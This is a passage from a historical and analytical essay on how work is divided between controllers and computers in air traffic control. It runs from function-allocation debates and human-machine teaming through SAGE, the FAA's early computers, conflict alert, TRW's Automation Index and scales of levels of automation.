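Their evidence for the list's descriptive adequacy is also weaker than it looks. They observe that in real systems machines usually collect data and carry out automatic control, while people diagnose, plan and decide, much as the list predicts. But the 1951 list was based partly on the kinds of work that society had already given to machines, and many later designers knew the list. The match therefore shows that this division is common, but not that it works well.

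They have a better answer to the proposal that designers should abandon function allocation. Citing a colleague, Gavan Lintern, they say that nobody who wants to work with engineers can take this seriously. An engineer has to decide what to build, and people cannot work well with a machine until somebody has decided what it will do. Dekker and Woods's objection is therefore best taken as a demand that designers, after provisionally giving a task to a machine, examine the controller's job again, because it has changed.

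### What makes a machine a team member

Researchers who accepted these criticisms began to study how people and machines could coordinate, rather than how one could replace the other. Their approach became known as human-machine teaming, which means designing automation so that it and people can coordinate on shared work and pass tasks back and forth. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, for example, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues centred design on how people and machines depend on each other.

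Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two basic properties of such systems. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, set a higher standard, which they took from teamwork among people. They gave four requirements:

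- The members have a "Basic Compact", an agreement, often unspoken, to work together and to tell the others if they are dropping out.
- Each can predict reasonably well what the others will do.
- Each can redirect the others as conditions and priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share, and repair it when it fails.

They apply these requirements to machines in ten challenges. A machine should, for example, show its status and intentions, interpret its partners' signals, and help negotiate goals and direct attention to what matters. Coordinating with it should not take so much work that people would be better off working alone.

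An autopilot can fail this standard even while flying the aircraft well. If ice builds up unevenly on the wings, the autopilot may correct for the imbalance without any sign to the crew. When it can no longer compensate, the pilots have to take over an aircraft in trouble with little warning. A fixed alarm would help, but Klein and colleagues note that such alarms tend to sound too early or too late. They also note that the more a system adapts to its user, the harder the user may find it to predict. This complicates the use of adaptive automation to solve the workload problem.

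In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into the kind of agreement to work together that people make. At best, they thought, a machine might join a team as a young child or a novice does.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee report written mainly with military work in mind, sets a lower threshold for team membership. An AI system can be a team member if it takes on roles and responsibilities and works interdependently with the other members. It does not have to resemble a person, because dogs and their handlers also make good teams. A soldier's helmet or map does not qualify, however much the soldier relies on it, because it has no role of its own.

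According to the chapter *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a team of people and AI will outperform either alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its output, and control it in time. The committee also wanted a person to be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons, so a machine can be a member of the team without having equal authority over decisions.

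These ideas have also reached air traffic control. In a foreword to *Human Factors Integration in ATM System Design*, a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Woods writes that capable automation is not enough by itself, and that designers have to combine it with responsible human roles so that the whole system can handle surprises. The research behind such advice is growing but not large. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a literature review, found 76 articles that reported empirical research and met its definition of the subject.

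### The case against the word "teammate"

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, thinks it is a mistake to describe computers as teammates. In a 2021 argument that the National Academies committee discusses, he accepts that a perfect teammate sounds appealing but asks whether designers can deliver one, or whether users will end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

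The committee conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being good teammates. It still defended the word "team" because it draws designers' attention to coordination and mutual support, and because members of a team need not be equal in ability or authority.

One experiment supports Shneiderman's worry about expectations. Researchers put a synthetic teammate into a three-member team that controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. According to the National Academies committee, the program communicated successfully in restricted English but did not anticipate what information its human partners would need. They had to ask for it, which delayed their work on targets. The people also began to follow the program's pattern of behaviour, and coordination broke down across the team. The program's ability to converse was a poor guide to how well it would coordinate. Language models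 now converse far more fluently than that program did, so people may be even more likely to expect them to have the other skills of a good colleague.

Charles Billings, a flight surgeon and NASA researcher, reached design principles similar to those of Klein and colleagues without treating the machine as a teammate. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings's view that automation must be a tool under people's full authority, since they remain responsible for safety. Billings nevertheless required automated systems to be predictable and to monitor their operators, and he wanted every intelligent system, human or automated, to have information about the others' intent.

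The two sides therefore disagree less than the two words suggest. Both want automation that people can predict and redirect, but they differ over who sets its goals. Klein and colleagues want a machine that can take part in negotiating them, whereas Shneiderman's supertool serves goals that people have set. The difference would matter to a controller when the software proposed putting the efficient flow of traffic ahead of something he wanted.

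### One conflict, divided in two ways

Sanchez and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with an example. Software for the airspace around a busy airport predicts that aircraft A and B will be in conflict in ten minutes, and proposes that A slow down a little and B speed up a little.

Suppose, for example, that aircraft A and B are each 40 nautical miles from the point where their routes merge, and both are flying at 240 knots. They would arrive together in ten minutes. If A slows at once to 230 knots and B speeds up to 250, B will arrive after 9.6 minutes, when A still has 3.2 miles to go. That is just over the three miles that controllers commonly need between aircraft on radar near an airport.

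The table shows one way to divide this work by the 1951 list, beside the division that Sanchez and colleagues propose.

| Part of the job | Divided by the list | Divided as teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the conflict | Software, because it can calculate many paths at once | Software, which also highlights the aircraft involved |
| Working out new speeds | Software, because this is deduction | Software, which also shows when the first change is due and how the traffic would develop |
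| Accepting or rejecting the solution | Controller, because this needs judgement | Controller, using information that the software lacks |
| Changing the solution | Controller, because this needs improvisation | Controller, who can adjust it and preview the result, or ask the software for another |
| Sending the instructions | Software, because this is routine | Software, after the controller has approved them |
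| Dealing with new information, such as bad weather | Controller, who notices it | Controller, who enters it so that the software can allow for it |

Most tasks go to the same party in both columns. The important difference is what the controller does when he accepts or rejects a solution. The list gives him "judgement" without specifying what he should judge, and the obvious choice is to have him check the software's work. He would then have to confirm that A and B are in conflict and that the new speeds separate them, and search for conflicts the software missed. This is nearly as much work as controlling the traffic without the software, and it makes him a backup for a machine that calculates better than he does.

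In the proposed design, the controller leaves the calculation to the software. He may know that the airport is considering a change of runway, which would put aircraft A on a different arrival route. The software lacks this information, so he rejects or alters a solution that is correct by the software's criteria. He keeps final authority but uses it on a question he is in a better position to answer.

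This design still relies on comparison. Sanchez and colleagues call it overly simplistic to give automation everything it can do better than a controller, but they still want each to perform the tasks at which it is better. The designer has to compare the two to find out that the controller has information about the runway that the software lacks. The comparison becomes unsound when the designer stops there and leaves the controller with whatever tasks remain.

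The proposal was a prototype display with no working automation behind it, so it shows how such a division might look but not how well controllers would perform. It also assumes that the software is reliable. If the software misses a conflict more than five minutes away, nobody else has the job of looking for it. Sanchez and colleagues accepted that this arrangement would require new definitions of controller and pilot error, and a separate official category for automation errors.

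## Why did the first computers keep records and leave decisions to people?

The United States Air Force had computers that could send steering commands to aircraft before most civilian control centres had any computers. They were part of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an air-defence system that entered service in 1958. Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the system after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Several of the laboratory's engineers thought the same equipment could control civilian traffic.

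### How SAGE followed and steered aircraft

One of them was David Israel, whose student thesis had described the Boston control centre. He later moved with the SAGE engineers to the new MITRE Corporation. Israel (1959), in *The Integration of Air Traffic Control and Air Defense*, explains how a SAGE direction centre worked. Each centre covered a roughly square area several hundred miles across. Radars sent it digital readings over telephone-quality circuits, and the computer converted all the readings to one coordinate system.

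The computer then linked successive readings into tracks, each an estimate of one aircraft's position, speed and heading. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers two nautical miles in fifteen seconds, so its next radar reading fifteen seconds later should be about two miles further along. A reading close to that point probably comes from the same aircraft. Either the computer or an operator could start a track, and the computer signalled for an operator's help when it could not maintain one. Flight plans, which staff entered on punched cards, helped identify the new tracks.

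About a hundred Air Force operators worked with the computer through push buttons and a light gun, a device they pointed at the screen to select a blip. They decided whether to intercept an intruder and, with the computer's help, chose which weapon to send. For selected types of attack, the computer then calculated the orders and sent them to the weapon by radio data link. In other cases an operator read them out. The computer therefore had real but narrow decision authority, because it could send a heading to an interceptor without anyone approving it first.

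Nobody found out how well SAGE would have worked in a war. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who thought it would have failed because it was easy to jam and its testers had hidden many of its flaws. Jamming matters less to civilian traffic, but tests that hid flaws would have been a poor reason to trust the system with airliners.

### Why keeping aircraft apart is a different problem

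A computer that separates traffic has to keep every aircraft away from every other, which is a larger task than guiding one interceptor to one target. Among *n* aircraft there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 aircraft make 190 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Most pairs are too far apart to matter, but the program has to check the distance before it can ignore them.

Air defense and air traffic control also need different information. SAGE obtained heights from separate radars when its computer requested them, but a controller needs the height of every aircraft, because two aircraft can safely cross at the same point if one is far enough above the other. A controller also needs to know each aircraft's planned route. A radar track can show that an airliner is flying east, but the controller needs its flight plan to know that it will turn north at the next fix.

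SAGE had none of the checks needed to keep aircraft separated. Crawford (2026), in the newsletter article *Air traffic control: the IBM 9020*, notes that it did not check whether two aircraft had the same height reserved or detect when they came too close. An interceptor pilot who arrived slightly off course could search for the target with his own radar, but the pilots of two airliners in cloud had no comparable way to correct an error.

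The two jobs could even conflict. Bassett, Alexander and colleagues (1957), engineers who drew up a plan for the White House, reported that ground staff were sending interceptors by roundabout routes to keep them clear of other traffic. This was safer for the traffic but too slow for air defence, and the team wanted steep climbing paths for interceptors instead.

### The Grand Canyon collision and the joint plan

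On 30 June 1956, a United Airlines aircraft and a Trans World Airlines aircraft collided near the Grand Canyon, killing all of the more than one hundred people on board. Both were flying east from Los Angeles through airspace without ground-based navigation aids. Murphy (1972), in *The Early History of the MITRE Corporation*, describes an immediate public outcry, after which senior officials finally paid attention to air traffic control. A government study group had already called for combining air traffic control with air defence in December 1955.

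Edward Curtis, President Eisenhower's special assistant for aviation facilities, was already organising another study. His *1957 Interim Report of the President's Special Assistant for Aviation Facilities Planning* (Curtis, 1957) recommended an independent Airways Modernization Board to mediate between the Commerce and Defense departments. Congress created the board in August 1957. The new Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was first called, absorbed the board in November 1958 and the CAA two months later.

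Bassett and colleagues, the engineers who planned the future system for Curtis, expected total traffic to double by 1975. Because a much larger share would fly under control, they thought the system would need ten times its existing capacity. They considered letting aircraft fly any path, with controllers stepping in only to resolve conflicts, but rejected this as impractical. Instead, a controller and a pilot would agree on a reserved path in advance, and the controller would check it against the other traffic before issuing the clearance. The team defined data processing as handling the information on which people base control, so even in a system with ten times the capacity, the computer's job would be to inform the controller.

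To test what SAGE methods could add, Israel's group ran an experiment called CHARM (CAA High Altitude Remote Monitor) on traffic above 24,000 feet around Boston. Staff typed flight plans into Whirlwind, an older MIT computer, which worked out when each flight should reach each fix. Assistants at the centre did the same arithmetic for the strips. Four people called track monitors checked the calculated positions against the radar returns and corrected them where necessary.

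The computer also looked for conflicts between flight plans. Two flights due over the same fix less than ten minutes apart were in conflict if their heights differed by less than 2,000 feet or if either flight had no specific height. For example, if one flight was due over Albany at 6.36 at 29,000 feet, and somebody then filed a plan for another at 6.43 at 30,000 feet, the computer would print the conflict in its reply to the second plan. It would not propose a solution, so a person still had to decide which flight to change.

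In tests with real aircraft from November 1958 to May 1959, about 70 per cent of attempts to match a flight plan to a radar return succeeded. The experimenters traced half of the failures to flight plans that were wrong or late, and could not explain the rest. Each monitor could handle only three to five flights, because Whirlwind did not track aircraft automatically as SAGE did. To avoid disturbing the working centre, extra staff copied the plans from the controllers' boards. This caused delays and gaps, which probably made the results worse. CHARM could handle only 24 flight plans, so the tests did not cover heavy traffic.

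In May 1959 the FAA and the Defense Department agreed to go much further and put controllers in the Air Force's future "super combat centers", where they would work beside air-defence staff and share the same radar tracks. The Air Force was planning nine of these centres, mostly underground, with faster computers that used transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Israel expected each centre to handle 200 to 500 aircraft at busy times, with a team for every 10 to 20 aircraft. He estimated that sharing could save up to a billion dollars compared with a separate civilian system.

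Israel also wanted to give the computer more to do than CHARM had. It would make standard decisions as far as possible, and the staff would take over in unusual circumstances, for example to resolve a conflict that the computer had found. One controller in each team would monitor the process. This was close to the arrangement that the psychologists of 1951 had warned against, because the controller would have to act when the situation was difficult. Israel did not specify which decisions were standard, and he listed conflict resolution as both a function of the computer and a task for controllers. Controllers would still speak to pilots by radio, at least at first.

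Israel warned that without better communication between controllers and computers, the new system might only give the controller an "electronic straitjacket". He also thought that pilots and controllers used to manual control might not readily accept a semi-automatic system.

### How the FAA came to turn away from SAGE

A programme called SATIN (SAGE Air Traffic Integration) was to test all this on an existing SAGE computer in Massachusetts, with up to 100 aircraft. MITRE's contract with the FAA began in October 1959. Two months later the Air Force decided not to build the super combat centres, mainly because of the cost of deep excavation and of communication lines that could survive a nuclear attack. MITRE then studied whether the ordinary SAGE centres could do the job instead.

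In the spring of 1960, eighteen controllers used SAGE equipment around Chicago, and later Detroit, to follow high-altitude flights and tell their pilots about other traffic. They reported favourably, and the FAA and the Air Force concluded that the service was feasible if SAGE had capacity to spare. According to Murphy, this condition was the FAA's main worry, because the Air Force had already cancelled one part of its plans and might cancel others. Some people in the FAA had also always doubted that automating control this far was wise. In October 1960 the FAA tried controlling high-altitude traffic from Chicago and Indianapolis with its own equipment.

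The worry about cancellation was well founded. Volmar recounts that the Air Force planned 46 direction centres in 1955 but built only 22, and five had already closed by the time the last one opened in 1963. An air traffic system housed in those centres would have lost its buildings for reasons unrelated to air traffic.

President Kennedy asked the FAA's new head, Najeeb Halaby, for a long-range plan in March 1961. Halaby set up a task force, Project Beacon, which reported within six months. According to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*, the task force urged wider use of general-purpose computers in place of the special systems then being developed for air traffic control. Giesecke (1963), an FAA official, concedes in *Navigation and Communication in Project Beacon* that the task force claimed little originality. He thought it was valuable because its clear decisions let the agency concentrate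 its efforts.

Project Beacon therefore mostly confirmed a change of direction that was already under way. The plan for new joint centres had been abandoned over a year earlier, and MITRE's contract ran out at the end of 1961. The FAA probably broke with SAGE because of concerns it already had, above all about depending on another agency's buildings and budget. A preference for general-purpose computers does not explain the break, since Israel described the SAGE computer as a general-purpose machine. The FAA still modelled the engineering of its later en route system on SAGE.

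### What the new computers did

Progress was slow at first, partly, according to Crawford, because Halaby gave the FAA's regional offices more power, which left nobody coordinating a national computer programme. In the mid-1960s only five en route centres had computers that could process flight plans. These computers calculated each flight's progress, checked the plans for errors and distributed the results to controllers. They did not connect the plans to the radar picture, so controllers still pushed plastic markers called shrimp boats across the screen.

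The Bureau of the Budget released the first large sum for modernisation in September 1964, eight years after the Grand Canyon collision. The money was for the first complete installation of a semi-automatic system, National Airspace System (NAS) En Route Stage A, at the Jacksonville centre in Florida. Its computer, the IBM 9020, arrived late in 1967.

The computer first divided a flight's route into fixes, estimated when the flight would reach each one, and printed strips for the sectors along the way. The controller gave the flight one of 4,096 four-digit codes (each digit runs from 0 to 7), and the pilot set it on the aircraft's transponder, a radio that replies automatically to a radar signal from the ground. The reply contained the code and, if the aircraft had the right equipment, its height to the nearest hundred feet. The computer looked up the code among its flight plans and displayed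 the flight's name and height beside its position on the screen, in a label called a data block.

The match replaced the shrimp boat and saved controllers many radio calls asking for heights, but it depended on equipment in the aircraft. Even in 1982, only about a third of the aircraft with transponders could report their height, according to *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System*, a chapter in an assessment for the US Congress. An aircraft flying visually without a working transponder had no data block unless someone entered the details by hand.

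Around busy airports, the Automated Radar Terminal System (ARTS) used the same method. It showed each aircraft's code, height, ground speed and flight number, when these were available. IT Legacy's *DOT ARTS III Study* (2024) traces the automation programme back to Project Beacon and reports that demand grew from 62 million passenger boardings in 1960 to 170 million in 1971.

By 1982 these systems were in use across the country, but the congressional assessment found that all control decisions were "made by human operators." The computers mainly collected, combined and displayed information, or passed it between centres more quickly. People also still sent almost all the messages to aircraft.

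Controllers decided on clearances, but the computers had more influence than their record-keeping role suggests. They filtered out radar signals that might obscure the controlled aircraft, and they attached names to positions. If the filter removed a real aircraft or the software labeled the wrong one, the controller would base his decision on a mistaken picture. Designers could therefore affect a controller's decisions without giving the computer authority to make them.

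### A warning without an instruction

In the 1970s the FAA added a program called conflict alert. It was a safety net, an automatic warning given only when normal separation is about to fail. CHARM had compared the times at which two flights were due over a fix, but conflict alert compared their tracks, so it could also detect a danger between fixes or after an aircraft had left its planned route.

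The program projects each aircraft's track forward a short time, usually about two minutes en route, at its present speed and direction. It then checks whether any two aircraft would be too close both horizontally and vertically. If so, it makes their data blocks flash.

Suppose two aircraft are level at 25,000 feet, where controllers must keep them five nautical miles apart. Aircraft A is flying east and is 20 miles from the point where their paths cross. Aircraft B is flying north and is 16 miles from it. They are now almost 26 miles apart, and both are flying at 480 knots, or eight miles a minute. In two minutes, B will be at the crossing point and A will be four miles short of it. That is less than the required five miles, so the program warns the controller. He has to decide whether to turn one aircraft, change its altitude, or do nothing because he has already dealt with the problem.

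That last case is common, because the program may not take account of what the controller and the pilots have agreed. Suppose B is climbing through 22,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute and is cleared to level off at 24,000, a thousand feet below A. If the program simply extends the climb, it will predict that B will pass through A's height in a minute and a half, and the data blocks will flash even though the clearance already keeps the two apart. Controllers call this a nuisance alert. Using the height in the clearance would prevent it, but then the program might not warn in time if the pilot failed to level off.

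Predictions of an aircraft's position become less accurate the further ahead they go. If the estimate of its direction is wrong by five degrees, the predicted position will be about 1.4 miles out after 16 miles. After 80 miles, or ten minutes, it will be seven miles out, which is more than the distance the controller is trying to keep between aircraft. A long forecast therefore gives controllers more time to act but produces many false warnings. If most warnings are false, controllers may respond more slowly to a real one.

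Conflict alert was a limited version of the machine monitor that psychologists had wanted in 1951. It could warn of a danger but could not stop a clearance or issue a new one.

### Why people kept the decisions

The table compares the division of work between people and computers in SAGE, the plan for the joint centres and the civilian en route system of 1982.

| Task | SAGE | Plan for the joint centres, 1959 | En route centres, 1982 |
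|---|---|---|---|
| Following aircraft on radar | Computer, with help from operators | Computer, with a controller checking | Computer, with help from controllers |
| Finding conflicts | Not part of the system | Computer | Controller, with short-range warnings from the computer |
| Choosing an aircraft's path | Computer, for some attacks, after operators chose the weapon | Computer for standard decisions, controller for unusual ones | Controller |
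| Sending instructions | Computer or operator | Controller | Controller |

The computers of 1982 had less authority over an aircraft's path than the older military ones, so technical limits cannot fully explain how work was divided between people and computers. Bassett and colleagues also mention Volscan, a 1950s system whose computer automatically scheduled aircraft approaching to land.

Computing power still limited any system for all traffic. Israel's upper estimate for one centre was 500 aircraft, which form 124,750 pairs. The SAGE computer carried out about 75,000 instructions a second, so fifty instructions for each pair would have taken it 83 seconds, on top of its other work. Programmers could reduce this time by comparing only aircraft that were near each other. Poor information was harder to overcome. In CHARM, wrong or late flight plans accounted for about 15 per cent of all attempted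 matches. A computer that decided automatically might act on a wrong plan, whereas a person who noticed the problem could telephone a colleague.

Another obstacle was that civilian aircraft, as late as 1982, had no digital link for receiving instructions, so controllers would have had to read out the computer's decisions. Automatic decisions were still possible, since SAGE operators sometimes read out the computer's orders. But automating decisions would have saved controllers little talking, while making them responsible for passing on choices they had not made.

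Engineers also had to allow for failures. A SAGE installation had some 60,000 vacuum tubes, and the Air Force kept a second computer ready in every centre. The 9020 was much better protected. It combined several computers, typically including three for the main calculations. Any two of these could carry the normal load, and if one failed, the software could replace it with the spare. If the whole system failed, controllers could fall back on simpler displays, which were easier to use because the controllers had been making the decisions and already had a plan for the traffic. This was a strong reason to keep people deciding, and it is consistent with the 1951 argument, though it is not clear how much it influenced the FAA.

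There is less evidence that controllers themselves prevented automation. Senior staff in 1950 generally thought that machines could not plan or decide, and in 1959 Israel expected resistance. But the eighteen controllers who tried SAGE liked it. They were testing an advisory service that left their authority intact, so their approval is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a computer that issued clearances.

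Institutional caution explains more of the choice to start with records. The FAA could not close the airspace while it tried out a new system, and Israel (1959) described testing SATIN properly without compromising the manual system as an unsolved problem. Bassett and colleagues had insisted that changes be "evolutionary, not revolutionary" and fit existing procedures. Record-keeping suited this approach because the FAA could introduce printed strips at one centre while its neighbours still wrote theirs by hand, and controllers could compare a computer's data block with the pilot's report. Automatic clearances would have been much harder to try out this way, because aircraft would have had to fly them.

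Records also had to come first because a computer cannot choose a safe path for an aircraft without accurate plans, positions and heights for the others nearby. The en route centres did not all have this information on their screens until 1975, so for most of the period the FAA was still building what an automatic decision would need. After that, missing records were a weaker reason to leave every decision to the controller.

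## How can a computer's share of a decision be measured?

In the early 1970s the FAA was installing en route computers that kept records, while people decided every clearance. The Department of Transportation expected this arrangement to become very expensive because more traffic had always required more controllers, and it forecast that flight operations would rise from about 140 million in 1972 to 321 million in 1995. In late 1972 the department hired TRW, an engineering company, to find out how much of the controllers' work could be automated. Mertes and Jenney (1974) reported the results in *Automation Applications in an Advanced Air Traffic Management System*.

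### Scoring 265 tasks

The TRW team divided air traffic management into 17 functions, and divided those into 265 tasks, each small enough to give entirely to a person or a machine. Keeping aircraft separated was one function. Its tasks included predicting each aircraft's path, estimating the probability of a conflict for each pair of aircraft and sending an instruction to the pilot.

The team then condensed the research on people and machines into about forty short statements of what machines do well, much as the Fitts list had done. One statement was "monitoring of infrequent events." The statements covered six abilities: monitoring, sensing, processing information, interpreting it, making decisions, and storing and retrieving information. Judges scored each task on every ability it needed, according to how closely the task matched the statements. The team did not ask the judges whether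 a machine should do the task, in order to limit the effect of their opinions about automation.

Twenty-seven engineers, computer specialists and other experts finished the rating task, producing about 21,000 ratings. The team combined these into one score for each task, the Automation Index. The judges agreed well overall, with a reliability of 0.82 where the team would have accepted 0.60, although the scores for 52 tasks were doubtful. Their agreement shows that they had similar ideas about machines, but those ideas could have been wrong. The judges also gave high scores to 20 of 22 tasks that computers were already doing, but experts in the field probably knew which tasks those were, which weakens this evidence for the index.

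The team used gaps in the ranked scores to divide the tasks into five levels. Each level adds to the ones before it.

| Level | What machines take over | Share of tasks automated | Operators needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Repetitive calculation and routine data processing | 15% | 413,510 |
| II | Detecting conflicts and suggesting solutions | 37% | 134,377 |
| III | Routine decisions and nearly all record-keeping | 64% | 22,279 |
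| IV | Routine messages to pilots and nearly all traffic planning | 86% | 10,370 |
| V | Everything, with people as monitors and managers of the machines | 100% | 0 |

To estimate staffing, the team multiplied the time a person needs for each task by how often the task would arise with 33,750 aircraft in the air at once. It added time for "induced tasks" (reading a display, entering data and talking to colleagues), which exist only because people and machines share the work. At level III, these made up 62 per cent of the work left to people. At level V, the team counted no hours for the people who were supposed to monitor the machines.

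The estimate of 413,510 people for level I is not believable. The existing system was also about 15 per cent automated, and it employed 24,708 people in 1972. Traffic was expected to grow 2.3 times by 1995, but the estimate is almost seventeen times the 1972 staff. Even without the 150,000 people assigned to record-keeping, it is more than ten times that staff. Many of the task times and all of the frequencies were estimates, and they were probably too high for work that people still did by hand. The table therefore overstates the savings from automation.

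### Who would do what

The team recommended a level slightly above III, with machines doing 179 of the 256 tasks that remained after it excluded a few, or 70 per cent. It expected a total staff of 16,651, compared with a planned 35,060 in 1982. In the en route centres, 400 people on duty would look after 22,500 aircraft, about 56 each. Some of the recommended allocations were:

| Task | Who would do it |
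|---|---|
| Predicting aircraft paths and the probability of conflicts | Machine |
| Choosing a change to prevent a conflict, and sending it to the pilot | Machine |
| Telling a pilot that he has strayed too far from his flight plan | Person |
| Finding out what a pilot intends after an abandoned landing | Person |
| Working out how much traffic the system can take | Person |
| Dealing with demand that exceeds this capacity | Machine |
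| Deciding what help an aircraft in an emergency needs | Person |

Machines would do all of the separation work, and people would handle all emergencies. Based on the ratings alone, machines would have done about half of the emergency tasks at level III. Mertes and Jenney explain that the team kept these tasks for people because emergencies were too rare for automation to save much labour, and the software would have been extremely complex. They did not argue that people would handle emergencies better.

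The team also departed from the ratings in the other direction by having the machine send pilots urgent warnings, which the judges had rated among the tasks least suited to a machine. It did this to keep closely linked tasks together and avoid passing work back and forth between people and machines.

The figure of 70 per cent is based on a count of tasks, in which filing a record and choosing an aircraft's path have equal weight. Readers cannot tell from it that machines would have complete control of separation. The method also assigned each task entirely to either people or machines. In practice, a computer might choose a new path but need a controller's approval, which gives it much less authority than if it could act alone.

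### Ten levels for one decision

Another way to measure the computer's share is to take a single decision and ask how much freedom the computer has in making it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, developed a scale for this while studying remote-controlled underwater vehicles, in which an operator at the surface and a computer both direct a mechanical arm. Later writers usually cite a shortened version, with ten steps:

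1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out.
7. It acts by itself and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts by itself and informs the person only if asked.
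9. It acts by itself and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

Tasks in real transport systems are rarely completely manual or completely automatic, according to *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, an article about classifying automation in practice. The steps in between therefore matter most to designers, and a single conflict shows how they differ.

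Suppose aircraft A and B are both at 27,000 feet, flying at 480 knots on tracks that cross at a right angle. A is 64 nautical miles from the crossing point and B is 60. If nobody acts, they will pass 2.8 miles apart in just under eight minutes, well under the required five miles. The computer's top-ranked solution is for B to descend to 26,000 feet. B has to start descending within about six minutes to get there in time.

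| Level | Who proposes the descent | What the controller can do | How long he has | What happens if he does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Computer | Use, change or ignore the suggestion, and give the instruction himself | About six minutes | B stays level and the conflict remains |
| 5 | Computer | Approve or reject it; the computer sends it once he approves | About six minutes | B stays level and the conflict remains |
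| 6 | Computer | Veto it | A set time, such as 30 seconds | B descends |
| 7 | Computer, which acts at once | Learn of it afterwards | No time to veto | B descends |
| 10 | Computer, which acts at once | Nothing | No time to veto | B descends |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer acts on a suggestion only if the controller approves it, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the controller rejects the suggestion in time. Suppose the computer makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong, and the controller fails to answer 50 in time. If wrong suggestions go unanswered as often as right ones, those 50 will include 49 good suggestions and one bad one. The 49 good suggestions would go unused at level 5, while at level 6 all 50 would be sent to pilots, including the bad one.

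This seems to favour the timed veto, but the two kinds of failure are not equally serious. In the 49 cases, the controller may still notice the conflict and solve it another way, whereas the bad instruction might send an aircraft that was in no danger towards another one. Controllers are also likely to miss more suggestions when the sector is crowded, which is when a wrong instruction can do the most harm.

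The level number does not show how long the controller has to veto a decision either. Five seconds and five minutes both count as level 6. If a controller needs forty seconds to check that 26,000 feet is free, a thirty-second veto period is of little use, and the system works almost as if it were at level 7.

### Dividing a decision into stages

The controller's choice also depends on what he can see. Suppose a third aircraft, C, is climbing towards 26,000 feet, but the computer has dimmed it on the screen because it isn't part of the conflict between A and B. The controller may then approve a descent he would have rejected if C had been shown at normal brightness. The system is at level 5 either way, but the computer has much more influence on the decision when it dims C.

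The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) deals with this by measuring automation along three dimensions. It is the second report of an expert panel that advised on automating the American system. The dimensions are:

- **Acquiring and integrating information.** The level is higher if the computer filters information, sends each user what he needs, converts raw data into more useful forms, gives its degree of confidence, checks sensors against each other and understands flexible requests.
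- **Selecting a decision and action.** This is the ten-level scale.
- **Carrying out the action.** This is either manual or automatic.

At levels 2 to 4, a controller could speak the clearance or press a key to send the computer's version by data link, a digital connection to the aircraft. Above level 4, there is no manual option. The dimensions are not perfectly separate, because a level 4 system with a send key is hard to distinguish from a level 5 system, in which the computer acts on the controller's approval.

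In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the process into four stages by separating the collection of information from its analysis. In the example, the computer acquires information when it gathers the positions and flight plans of A and B, analyses it when it predicts that they will pass 2.8 miles apart, decides when it selects the descent, and acts when it sends the instruction. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage.

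The conflict alert of the 1970s was highly automated in the first two stages and not at all in the last two. When a controller chooses the descent himself and has the computer send it, the decision is manual but the action is automated. TRW's five levels could not represent this arrangement, because machines took over routine decisions at level III and routine messages to pilots only at level IV. The four-stage model can represent it, because it does not fix the order in which designers automate the stages.

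### How far to automate a risky decision

The 1998 panel also recommended high levels of automation for collecting and presenting information, provided the equipment was reliable. For decisions, it wanted the limit on automation to depend on uncertainty and risk. According to the National Research Council, a computer that hands an aircraft over to the next controller takes an action with predictable results and little risk. Sending a clearance is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

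The panel therefore accepted high levels of automation for decisions with little uncertainty and risk. When there was more of either, the computer should at most suggest one preferred action, which is level 4. The controller should also speak the instruction or enter it by hand, which would encourage him to review it first. By this standard, the computer could propose that B descend, but a person would have to give the instruction.

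The panel gave largely the same reasons as the 1951 report: automation eventually fails, and the controller who then has to take over may be inattentive, unaware of the traffic and out of practice. The National Research Council added that the controller may communicate less with colleagues. Safety in such a failure depends on how much more time people have than they need to respond. Automation could reduce this margin by letting more aircraft into the same airspace, which would leave less time to respond, and by making controllers slower to take over.

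Designers could still go beyond level 4 if they prevented these problems and gave people a way to recover from failures and resolve any conflicts that followed. The panel also suggested that designers who automated decisions to a high degree should consider making the automation adaptable.

This was sensible advice, but there was little evidence from control rooms. The panel's first report, the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), acknowledged that most of what researchers knew about the effects of automation came from aircraft cockpits. In 1998 the panel asked for experiments on how quickly people respond to unlikely emergencies. It also did not say how much uncertainty or risk would make level 4 the limit, so two designers could apply the rule to the same decision and reach different answers.

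Under the panel's rule, a controller would have to consider every solution and issue every instruction, so his attention would still limit the traffic that a sector could take. TRW, by contrast, could expect one person to look after 56 en route aircraft because its machine would resolve conflicts alone.

### What a single number hides

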